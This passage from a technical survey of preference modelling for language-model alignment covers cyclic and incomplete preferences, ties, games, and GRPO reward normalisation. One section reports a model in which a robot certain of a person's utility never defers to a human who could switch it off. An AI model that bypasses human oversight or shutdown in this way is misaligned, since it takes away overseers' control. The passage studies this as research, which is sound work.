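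A single score can get at most 66.7% of the preferences in a cycle of three right, and three of the four Bradley–Terry results come near that ceiling, although the researchers describe the model's performance as close to random guessing. The test shows that vectors can represent cyclic preferences without showing that people have such preferences, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the question from one pair to the next without telling the model.

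### Where the benchmark gains come from

The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores a chosen response above a rejected one. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B-it as the base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains came mainly on chat questions, and the larger model's accuracy fell slightly on safety and reasoning.

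These gains probably don't come from representing cycles in the test data. Each test item has one chosen and one rejected response, so a single score could in principle get every item right. Cycles in the training data could still matter, since fitting them with a single score might make a model's scores worse elsewhere. But Sun and colleagues noted that datasets of this kind usually contain no direct cycles.

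Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the vector model also rescales its outputs for each prompt, holds its vectors to a fixed length, and divides its log-odds by 0.1 in the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the first two features. With the larger base model and vectors of length 8, removing either or both lowered average accuracy to between 90.4% and 90.8%, about the same as the Bradley–Terry model's 90.6%. But with vectors of length 2 or 4, removing both left accuracy at about 91.5%, and with the smaller base model the gain remained after every such change. The vectors seem to help, but these experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the ability to represent cycles and how much from a larger and differently scaled output.

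Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either with an existing self-play method, SPPO, or with their own method, GPO, which uses log-odds instead of win probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table gives the results after three rounds of training, with Bradley–Terry first and the general preference model second.

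| Size of preference model, method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

In all 12 comparisons across the three rounds, the vector model had a higher raw win rate and produced longer answers, but its length-adjusted win rate was lower in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may give more weight to thoroughness. When they changed the training method to correct for length, the adjusted win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%. Length therefore explains the downstream gains at least as well as cycles do.

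A more direct test would give a single-score model the same extra capacity and scaling, measure how cyclic the training data are, and check whether the pairwise model's advantage grows with the number of cycles. None of the experiments with language models described here does this.

### Games that look beyond the average

Two policies can have the same average win rate of 50% even if one ties with every rival response and the other always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. The ordinary preference game treats these policies alike. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, want training to distinguish them, because an acceptable average can hide severe harm to a few users. They replace the average with a risk measure that can give bad outcomes more weight, whether outcomes vary across rival responses, prompts or groups of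 annotators.

Under an extreme risk measure, a response's value is its lowest win rate against any rival. In the running example, this value is 40% for A and C and 30% for B. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A and C probabilities of 42% each and B 16%. The ordinary game gives A 37%, B 24% and C 39%.

Horwitz and colleagues prove that training a single policy against itself still works for a broad class of risk measures. They report better safety results without a significant fall in the average win rate. Their proposal also drops the assumption, kept in Fishburn's theory, that a policy's value is an average over outcomes.

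Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object to both RLHF and the Nash approach. When preferences form a cycle, the response RLHF favours can depend on which pairs annotators compared. The Nash approach avoids this but may randomise, and each player has to learn against an opponent who keeps changing. Their method has the players move in turn. A Leader gives a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader learns to choose responses that are hard to improve on.

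In the running example, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader wins 40% of the time with A or C and 30% with B, so it avoids B and is indifferent between A and C. Without a KL penalty, this game always has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

The Follower can also help a user who keeps asking for another answer. If the user is one of the three annotators in the 2/3 cycle and will accept only their favourite, independent draws from the Nash policy include it 56% of the time within two attempts and 70% within three. A Follower that moves through the cycle reaches it 67% of the time within two attempts and always within three. However, sampling from the Nash policy without repeats would do equally well.

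Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on prompts from a dataset of 11,826 human-annotated conversations. They evaluated the results using a preference model fitted to the same dataset.

| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF | Wins against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 59.3% | | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
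| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader was no better than Nash-MD, so the gain came from the second attempt. That attempt requires an extra response, but extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When the model trained with Nash-MD revised its own answers, people were estimated to prefer the new version only 49.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the Follower revised the same answers. Training a model to revise clearly made its revisions better, which would be useful whether or not people's preferences contain cycles.

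In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the Follower raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 8.8% to 44.6%, and the Leader raised it to 35.0%. But accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 67.5% to 61.9% with the Follower, while it rose to 71.7% with the Leader. The test shows that the method works at that size, but not whether it works better than RLHF or Nash methods, because it included no version of either trained with the same feedback.

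### Cost, random answers and small margins

The most practical objection is that pairwise preferences require more computation. Swamy and colleagues point out that a preference model needs at least two responses to a prompt before it can score either, while a reward model can score one alone. Self-play removes the need for a second policy, and representing responses as vectors removes most of the extra comparisons. Many reward-based methods already sample several responses per prompt, so the difference in computation is smaller than it first appears.

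Supporters of this view disagree about whether responses should be chosen at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider an even split fair when people's preferences form an even cycle. Pásztor and colleagues reply that randomising may be undesirable where users need consistent answers. The equilibrium does not randomise when one response wins a majority against every other, even if the majorities are small, because that response gets a probability of 1. However, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under one model of random preferences, majority cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

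Randomising also doesn't make people better off on average in the basic cycle, because every policy has an average utility of 0.5 under the three annotators' earlier utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The even split does treat the annotators equally, since each gets their favourite a third of the time. A better welfare argument, which doesn't depend on cycles, is that the game achieves the minimum distortion in Gölz and colleagues' model.

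The equilibrium can also depend on very small margins. If A beats B 50.2% of the time and the other two win rates in the cycle are 50.1%, the equilibrium is still 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Estimating a win rate with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 250,000 comparisons, so nobody would know these probabilities reliably. Getting them wrong would matter little by the game's own standard, because no policy could lose more than 50.2% of the time, but users could see very different answers as a result.

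Munos and colleagues give an example that favours the game. Three almost equally common types of people have preferences that form a cycle. If one type's share is 3 points below a third and the other two are each 1.5 points above, the equilibrium probabilities are 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. These probabilities change smoothly as the shares change, while a policy that maximises a fitted score can jump from always giving one response to always giving another. The game loses this advantage when there is no cycle. With two responses, the equilibrium switches completely from one to the other when the share of people who prefer the second rises from 49% to 51%. A KL penalty smooths the switch in both approaches.

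If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a developer might want the model to give each answer in those proportions, but the equilibrium of the unpenalised game is always to give A. In 2025, Zhekun Shi and colleagues studied whether a different payoff could fix this. They found payoffs that preserve majority winners, but proved that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

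Adding a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem in general. If two responses start out equally likely, the game matches a 60–40 split at β = 0.25 but a 90–10 split only at β = 0.18. A single score does better here, because RLHF with equal starting probabilities and β = 1 reproduces both splits exactly if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

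## The view that incomplete preferences are the larger problem

Reward models and pairwise preference models both require a judgment on every pair of responses, and annotators usually have to give one. Some researchers think this requirement does more harm than cyclic preferences do, because a person may have no judgment to give. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such cases "preferential gaps": the person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes RLHF and DPO on the same grounds, since both usually assume that each person can rank all outcomes.

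### Telling a missing preference from indifference

Someone who is indifferent between two options and someone who cannot rank them will both decline to pick, so philosophers use a test to tell them apart. For example, a novelist asks a chatbot for feedback on a first draft. Response A is frank, response B is encouraging, and an annotator prefers neither. A third response, A+, is A with a clearer example, and the annotator prefers it to A. If the annotator were indifferent between A and B, they would also prefer A+ to B. If they still have no preference between A+ and B, they were not indifferent between A and B.

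*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) applies the small-improvement test to a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Being able to contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled his choice. Wang holds that the choice would remain hard even if the student could foresee every consequence, because the difficulty lies in how to weigh such different values. A minority of philosophers think instead that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and the person just can't tell which.

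A person can also pass the test because of poor discernment. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person who has a single utility but can't tell two options apart unless their utilities differ by more than some limit. If the limit is 1, and A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.2, this person notices that A+ is better than A, but not that it is better than B.

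If we instead improve B by the same 1.2, B+ has a utility of 1.7, and the person notices that it beats A. Whenever both improvements are noticeable, the person can rank at least one of the two pairs, A+ against B or B+ against A. The lead of A+ over B and the lead of B+ over A add up to the sum of the two improvements, which exceeds 2, so at least one lead must exceed 1. Someone who can rank neither pair has a gap in their preferences that limited discernment of this kind doesn't explain.

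### Expected utility without completeness

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that without this axiom, given a suitable continuity condition, there is still a utility function that gives a higher average to one lottery than to another whenever the person prefers the first. But a higher average no longer implies a preference. For the annotator above, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A+, B and A are acceptable, but so are 2, 3 and 1. Both put A+ above A, but they also rank B against A+ and A, where the annotator has no preference.

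Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered the preferences exactly in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, U. If someone's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, then p is at least as good as q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the average of u under the lottery p. The person prefers p if, in addition, at least one of the averages is strictly higher. If all the averages are equal, the person is indifferent. If some utilities favour p and others favour q, the person has no preference.

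Two utilities are enough for the novelist's feedback, one for candour and one for encouragement.

| Response | Candour | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A+ | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| M, a mixture of criticism and praise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both utilities rank A+ above A, but they differ on M versus A and on every pair that contains B. However, a policy that tosses a coin between A and B averages 0.5 on each utility, so the annotator prefers M to that policy despite having no preference between M and A or between M and B. The theory therefore still compares policies by their average utility, but it uses several utilities and leaves some pairs of policies unranked.

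Some philosophers argue that rational people must nevertheless have complete preferences, because gaps expose them to exploitation. Someone who holds A+ might swap it for B, having no preference between them, and then swap B for A for the same reason. They end up with A, which is worse than the A+ they started with. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives the fullest version of this argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with two replies from 2023, by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. The person can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up A+, they can keep B and refuse A. This rule makes the choice between A and B depend on which options the person has already turned down, and a fixed score for each response can't express that.

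### What a forced choice records

Suppose annotators with these preferences must always pick a response. They choose A+ over A 95% of the time, but they have no view about how B compares with either, so they split evenly on the other two pairs. The log-odds of A+ beating A are log 19, or 2.94, and the other two log-odds are zero. The cycle sum is therefore 2.94, larger than the 2.08 of the three annotators' cycle.

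| | Win probability in the data | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ beats A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ beats B | 50% | 66% |
| B beats A | 50% | 66% |

If each pair makes up a third of the data, the best scores are 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. The model then predicts that A+ beats B about two times in three, although nobody prefers A+ to B. It also underestimates how often people choose A+ over A, which is the only preference they have. The excess loss is 0.070 nats per comparison, compared with 0.057 for the cycle.

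A search for majority cycles would miss the problem here, because the data contain only two even splits and one clear favourite. But the data violate strong stochastic transitivity. A+ beats A 95% of the time and A beats B half the time, so A+ should beat B at least 95% of the time, but it does so only half the time. A researcher who assumed that every annotator had a complete ranking would probably blame careless labelling or inconsistent annotators.

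The invented preference affects the policy once training begins. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and three responses that start out equally likely, the optimal policy produces A+ 99.9% of the time and B almost never. A+ ranks above B because the data include A. If annotators had compared A+ and B with a worse version of B instead, B would have come first. Which of two unranked responses wins can therefore depend on which inferior variants the developer happened to sample.

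The preference game handles this example better. Without a penalty, every mixture of A+ and B is an equilibrium and none includes A, so the game leaves the choice between A+ and B open, as the annotators did. With the same penalty as before, its equilibrium gives A+ 52% of the time, B 44% and A 4%. But the game still cannot record why the annotators split evenly. A developer who saw only the A–B comparison would not know whether to offer users a choice or treat the responses as interchangeable.

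### Why a rational annotator looks error-prone

Benavoli and colleagues show how such data could come from one consistent person. They suppose that the person has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The weight varies randomly from one choice to the next around an average t. If d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which x exceeds y on the two utilities, the person picks x approximately with probability

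Φ([t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|])

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and τ measures how much the weight varies. This is Thurstone's model with one change. In Thurstone's model the noise is the same for every pair, whereas here it grows with the disagreement between the two utilities.

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the annotator in the novelist example chooses A+ over A every time, A over B half the time, and A+ over B 52% of the time. To an observer who assumes a single utility, the annotator looks perfectly reliable on one pair and close to random on the others. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forced comparisons make a fully rational person look boundedly rational (prone to error), and that current alignment is "flawed from the start".

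They think this matters for human control of AI. In their model, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off. A robot that is certain of the person's utility, and believes that the person makes mistakes, never gains by deferring. Forcing people to choose between incomparable options can lead the robot to believe that someone makes mistakes when they don't. If the person can instead report that two options are incomparable, no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person on all the utilities at once.

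The argument has two weak points. First, the proof that the robot never defers assumes that the robot is certain of the person's utility. If a developer kept the forced comparisons but represented the robot's uncertainty, the robot would sometimes defer, namely when it expected deferring to turn out at least as well as acting or doing nothing. Second, letting the person report incomparable options gives a weaker result than the original. With a single utility and an uncertain robot, deferring to a rational person is the best action, but with several utilities it may be only one of several actions that the robot cannot rank.

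These choice frequencies also do not prove that the annotator has a gap in their preferences. Someone with a single utility function might compare A+ with A reliably because the two texts are nearly identical, and compare either with B unreliably because B differs from both in many ways. This would produce the same forced choices. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to let annotators say that they have no preference.

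### Ties

The simplest extra label is a tie. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes an old practice of counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model instead give ties their own probability.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a response wins only if its perceived lead exceeds a threshold α, so its chance of winning falls from σ(d) to σ(d − α), where d is its lead in score. A tie takes up the remaining probability. Roger Davidson proposed a different rule in 1970, which makes the three outcomes proportional to

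A wins: exp(r(A))  B wins: exp(r(B))  tie: 2ν · exp([r(A) + r(B)]/2)

where ν controls how common ties are. The comparisons that don't end in a tie then still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which is not true of Rao and Kupper's model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes. The *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's rule to choices among more than two items.

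The table shows what each model predicts for a score difference of 2.2, if equally good responses tie half the time.

| Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins | Better response's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | | 10% | 90% |
| Rao–Kupper | 75% | 21% | 4% | 95% |
| Davidson | 56% | 38% | 6% | 90% |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model but have to pick a winner, and toss a coin when they see a tie, the Bradley–Terry fit makes every gap between scores too small. In the table's example, the better response wins 86% of forced comparisons, so the fitted gap is 1.79 instead of 2.20. The error has a limit, 0.51 for this threshold. Larger true gaps always produce larger fitted gaps, so forcing people to break real ties compresses the scale without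 changing the order. Forcing them to rank A+ against B was worse, because it created an order where there was none.

Developers often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO. When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to ordinary DPO in translation and summarisation tests, the results got worse, since DPO requires a winner for each pair. They also tried replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with two models that allow ties, in which a tie pulls the two responses' scores together. With either model, adding tied pairs did not worsen the results in this way and kept the policy closer to its starting point.

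That treatment suits two equally good translations, but not incomparable responses. If annotators label A–B and A+–B as ties, the labels pull the scores of A and A+ towards that of B, while the comparison of A+ with A pushes those two apart. Davidson's model can be fitted by counting a win as one point and a tie as half, then matching each response's expected points to its actual points. The fitted scores therefore still rank A+ first, B second and A third, as before, although the annotators recorded their hesitation as ties and did not express that ranking.

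The experiments with ties don't show how often a tie reflects conflicting strengths rather than equal quality. Liu and colleagues found that their model outperformed the standard one on data in which language models had labelled the ties, and they name the lack of human data as their main limitation. Chen and colleagues identified tied pairs by how close their automatic scores were. Neither procedure could distinguish the two kinds of tie.

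Data on images suggest that the distinction between indifference and incomparability matters. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to rate edited images separately for following the instruction and for visual quality. They report that when two images tie overall, each is often better on one of the two criteria. They enter such a pair in the training data twice, with opposite winners. The combined training loss on the two labels is lowest when the model gives each image an even chance of being preferred, so as far as the overall preference goes, this is the same as the old practice of counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. *SoliReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for video, uses ties only between two good samples and warns that treating other pairs as ties can weaken the model's ability to tell samples apart.

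### Letting annotators abstain

If developers discard the pairs that annotators can't compare, as Christiano and colleagues did, only the comparison between A+ and A remains in the novelist example. The invented evidence about B disappears, but the reward model must still give B a score. The remaining data don't determine that score, so it depends on how the network generalises from other texts.

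Drago and colleagues therefore keep the abstention as information. Their annotators have four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives each option one utility per objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's leads on each. For one setting of the model's constants, the probabilities of the four labels are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers:

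- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: 1
- incomparable: |δ₁ − δ₂|/2

If the first option has a much higher utility than the second on both dimensions, the model predicts that annotators will most often call it better. If it is much higher on one dimension and much lower on the other, the most likely judgment is that the two are incomparable. This model can reproduce the small-improvement test. Suppose A has utilities of 10 and 0, B has 0 and 10, and A+ has 13 and 3. The model then predicts that annotators will say A+ is better than A 84% of the time, and will call each of them incomparable with B more than 99% of the time.

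The extra label makes fitting harder. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, so fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can keep this property if it also behaves sensibly when the leads are very large or zero. Roughly, this is because the label "incomparable" fits two opposite situations, in which the first option leads on one objective or on the other. The options are equal halfway between these situations, where a different label must be the most likely. Fitting the model also requires knowing the number of objectives in advance, and finding the smallest number that explains a set of labels is computationally intractable in general. These results concern an agent's behaviour over time, and applying them to chatbot responses would require new data because existing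 preference datasets rarely include an incomparable label.

An AI judge would also have to use the label well. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four language models with questions about lists of preferences, which sometimes left the answer open. The models did much worse on the open questions, and in several settings they almost never said that the answer was undetermined. When neither of two bundles was better item by item, all four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20.

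On partially ordered lists, offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions the list left open, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the answer followed from the list. Developers have since released stronger models, and these questions tested reasoning about other people's stated preferences, not a judge's own verdicts. Still, the results are a reason to check an AI judge's abstentions against human ones before training on them.

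### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can also avoid overall verdicts by learning a separate reward for each value or each group of people. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer. Several teachers with conflicting priorities compare short stretches of behaviour, and each teacher's choices train a separate reward model. The method then trains a population of policies that balance the teachers' priorities differently, and each user can pick one. Its results were closer to those of a system with access to the true rewards than were the results of methods that merged the teachers' feedback.

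This method keeps conflicts between teachers visible, but each teacher still has to choose a winner in every comparison. It would not help the annotator torn between candour and encouragement unless someone asked about the two qualities separately.

Wang argues that having several objectives doesn't by itself let an AI system recognise a hard choice. A weighted sum of objectives always produces a winner or an exact tie. The usual alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that no other option beats on all the objectives. But it can keep both options even when the choice is easy. In Wang's example, it keeps both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each is better in one respect. It also keeps points on an indifference curve, even though the consumer finds them equally good.

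This criticism applies to rewards that treat each objective as a separate utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem allows a more flexible set, in which each utility is a different way of weighing all the objectives. Any reasonable weighing puts preventing the Holocaust above the cake, so the set yields a clear preference. Every utility in the set gives equal values to two points on the consumer's indifference curve. Wang suggests an ensemble as one way to identify hard choices. The difficulty is learning which weighings belong in the set, which requires annotators to report gaps in their preferences.

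### A chatbot has to answer anyway

The main practical objection to this view is that a policy has to respond to every prompt. Whatever the annotators think of candour and encouragement, the novelist will get one response, and a score is a convenient way to choose it. Aumann's result supports this objection, since a single utility function can respect every preference that people do have. In the A+ example, the only preference is for A+ over A, and the fitted scores respect it. Since nobody prefers B to A+, a user who gets A+ has no reason to complain.

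Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the harm comes from repetition over many answers. A person who picks arbitrarily between two careers once does little harm, but a system trained on invented preferences may steer people towards the same career every time, or towards a particular kind of society, before they have formed a view. In the A+ example, the trained policy almost never produces B, so users who might have come to prefer B rarely see it.

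A chatbot can also avoid choosing a side by asking the novelist what kind of feedback would help, or by offering both kinds. Annotators can compare a clarifying question with other responses, so a reward model can learn to score it higher. This works only if the sampled responses include such questions and annotators prefer them to a direct answer, and training on comparisons doesn't guarantee either condition.

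It is also unclear who should settle a hard choice once an agent has recognised it. People can often deliberate until they form a preference, but Wang doubts that current AI agents can do more than pick arbitrarily. An agent could in principle revise its own objectives, but the benefits and drawbacks of giving it that kind of autonomy are unclear. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. It seems out of place in a choice like the one facing Sartre's student, where the case for handing the decision back to the user is much stronger.

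Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept using a single score within a narrow task, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, because people are usually willing to trade off the considerations involved. The dispute is therefore partly about how many prompts resemble these tasks and how many resemble the student's dilemma. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experiments by economists, published in 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Neither experiment concerned chatbot responses, and we can't tell from datasets of forced choices how often annotators had no preference.

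## Whether maximising average reward requires expected utility

Even if every annotator had complete and transitive preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model fitted their choices perfectly, training would still average the scores, a step that no annotator was asked about. Without the KL penalty, ranking policies by that average satisfies the vNM axioms whatever the annotators prefer, because the average is linear in the policy's probabilities. It remains an open question whether people would rank policies in the same order.

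### The same ranking, opposite gambles

The table shows two sets of scores for the same three responses, with the win probabilities that would produce them.

| Scores (worst, middle, best) | Middle beats worst | Best beats middle | Best beats worst | Even gamble between worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | 95% | 1.5, better than the middle response |
| 0, 2, 3 | 88% | 73% | 95% | 1.5, worse than the middle response |

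The ranking is the same in both rows. The data differ only in which of the two gaps annotators judge more reliably, and this determines whether the gamble or the middle response has the higher average reward.

Choice frequencies can fix a cardinal scale, as Debreu showed, but the scale measures attitudes to risk only if the log-odds of choosing one response over another are proportional to the difference between their vNM utilities, with the same constant for every pair and every prompt. Comparisons of finished responses can't test this. Two people could both choose at the rates in the first row, and so produce indistinguishable comparison data, but differ over the gamble. One has vNM utilities of 0, 1 and 3 and would take the gamble. The other has the square roots of those numbers, 0, 1 and 1.73, so the gamble is worth only 0.87 to them and they would take the middle response.

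*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that people may turn their judgements into choices in different ways, and proposes using interface design and annotator training to bring those choices closer to the assumed model. This could improve the model's fit, but it would not show how people choose between gambles.

If a policy gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half, a developer with a million users faces little uncertainty about the overall result, since about half a million people will get each response. Ranking policies by average reward then involves a judgement about how to weigh one user's bad answer against another's good one, and a developer could reject that judgement without being risk-averse.

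### When only the order counts

With one prompt and no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, so the gaps between scores don't matter.

Best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score, also depends only on the order of the scores. With three equally likely responses and n = 4, it returns the best one 80% of the time, the middle one 19% and the worst one 1%, whether the scores are 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that picks among the n draws at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. In this variant the size of the gaps between scores matters, and as n grows the result approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

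Under that penalty, the two sets of scores lead to different policies. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the policy gives the middle response 11% of the time when the scores are 0, 1 and 3, and 26% of the time when they are 0, 2 and 3.

A developer can remove this dependence by replacing each score with the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, counting ties as half. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this the calibrated reward. It depends only on the order of the scores, so for the three responses it is always 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The even gamble then ties with the middle response. If the developer instead uses the logarithm of the calibrated reward, the middle response wins. Using the logarithm matches a known method for training a model to imitate best-of-n selection.

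Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any procedure a developer applies to the trained model's outputs, training on some transformation of the reward gives the policy with the best win rate after that procedure, net of the KL penalty. The transformation needed for a model whose users will see the best of several attempts differs from the one needed for a model facing attackers who keep trying until they get the worst answer. In experiments, suitable transformations raised these win rates by 3–8%. The right spacing between rewards therefore depended on how people would use the model, not on anyone's attitude to risk.

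### Trading one prompt against another

A language model answers all prompts with the same weights, so an update that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start. Training had traded performance on these examples for performance on others, without any information about which mattered more.

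Whitfill and Slocum use two models to illustrate the danger of labels that record only which response wins. One model fixes a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 units each. The labels favour the second model by two prompts to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always choose the preferred model from such labels, because two developers may agree about the better response to every prompt but weigh the prompts differently. They would then supply identical labels but want different models.

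They state in their appendix that preferences over whole models satisfy the four vNM axioms of expected utility exactly when they rank models by the expected value of some reward r(x, y), summed over all prompts. This reward is unique up to one multiplier shared by every prompt and a separate constant added for each prompt.

Adding a constant to every score on one prompt changes every policy's average there by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how policies compare. The constant also cancels in the KL-penalised solution. Multiplying the scores on one prompt by 5 can change how policies compare, because it gives that prompt five times as much weight.

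The Bradley–Terry model also leaves the constants free, but it sets the scale on each prompt by how decisively annotators choose. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Since the choice frequencies are about the same for both pairs, the gaps in score are too.

They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 judgements from five labellers. In one test, labellers also compared two whole models that differed on only three prompts. In this setup, DPO amounts to counting which model wins more prompts, and the new method amounts to adding up the money. Adding up the money picked a model the labeller liked at least as well as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for counting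 wins. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%.

This is good evidence that strength of preference matters across prompts and that win/lose labels don't record it. It is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry scores themselves, because DPO had no repeated choices from which to estimate how often each response is preferred. The sums were also hypothetical, and treating them as vNM utilities assumes that people are risk-neutral about money.

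### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless for the same reason that adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards is. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so if one prompt has rewards of 0 and 10 and another has rewards of 0 and 0.1, GRPO treats the two gaps as equal.

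Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in groups of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so only their order matters and the reward term matches that of the preference game. In very large groups, the method maximises average reward divided by the standard deviation of reward on that prompt. This keeps the relative spacing of rewards within a prompt but removes differences in scale between prompts. Without the division, the method maximises ordinary average reward.

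With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, build on an earlier result that GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. An improvement on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as an equal improvement on one that it solves half the time. Their figures imply that this ratio falls to about 1.3 with groups of eight, because many groups on the hard prompt contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raised the share of the training signal going to very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

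The arcsine objective isn't an expected utility. Suppose policy A solves one prompt 20% of the time and never solves a second, while policy B does the reverse. A third policy that picks A or B by coin toss solves each prompt 10% of the time. All three have an average success rate of 10%, but the arcsine objective gives A and B 0.46 each and the third policy 0.64. The vNM independence axiom requires a mixture of two equally good policies to be as good as either. A widely used method can therefore violate this axiom even when a program supplies the rewards and no human preference is involved. Dr. GRPO, a later version, drops the division and maximises the average success rate again.

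### Reshaping the scores

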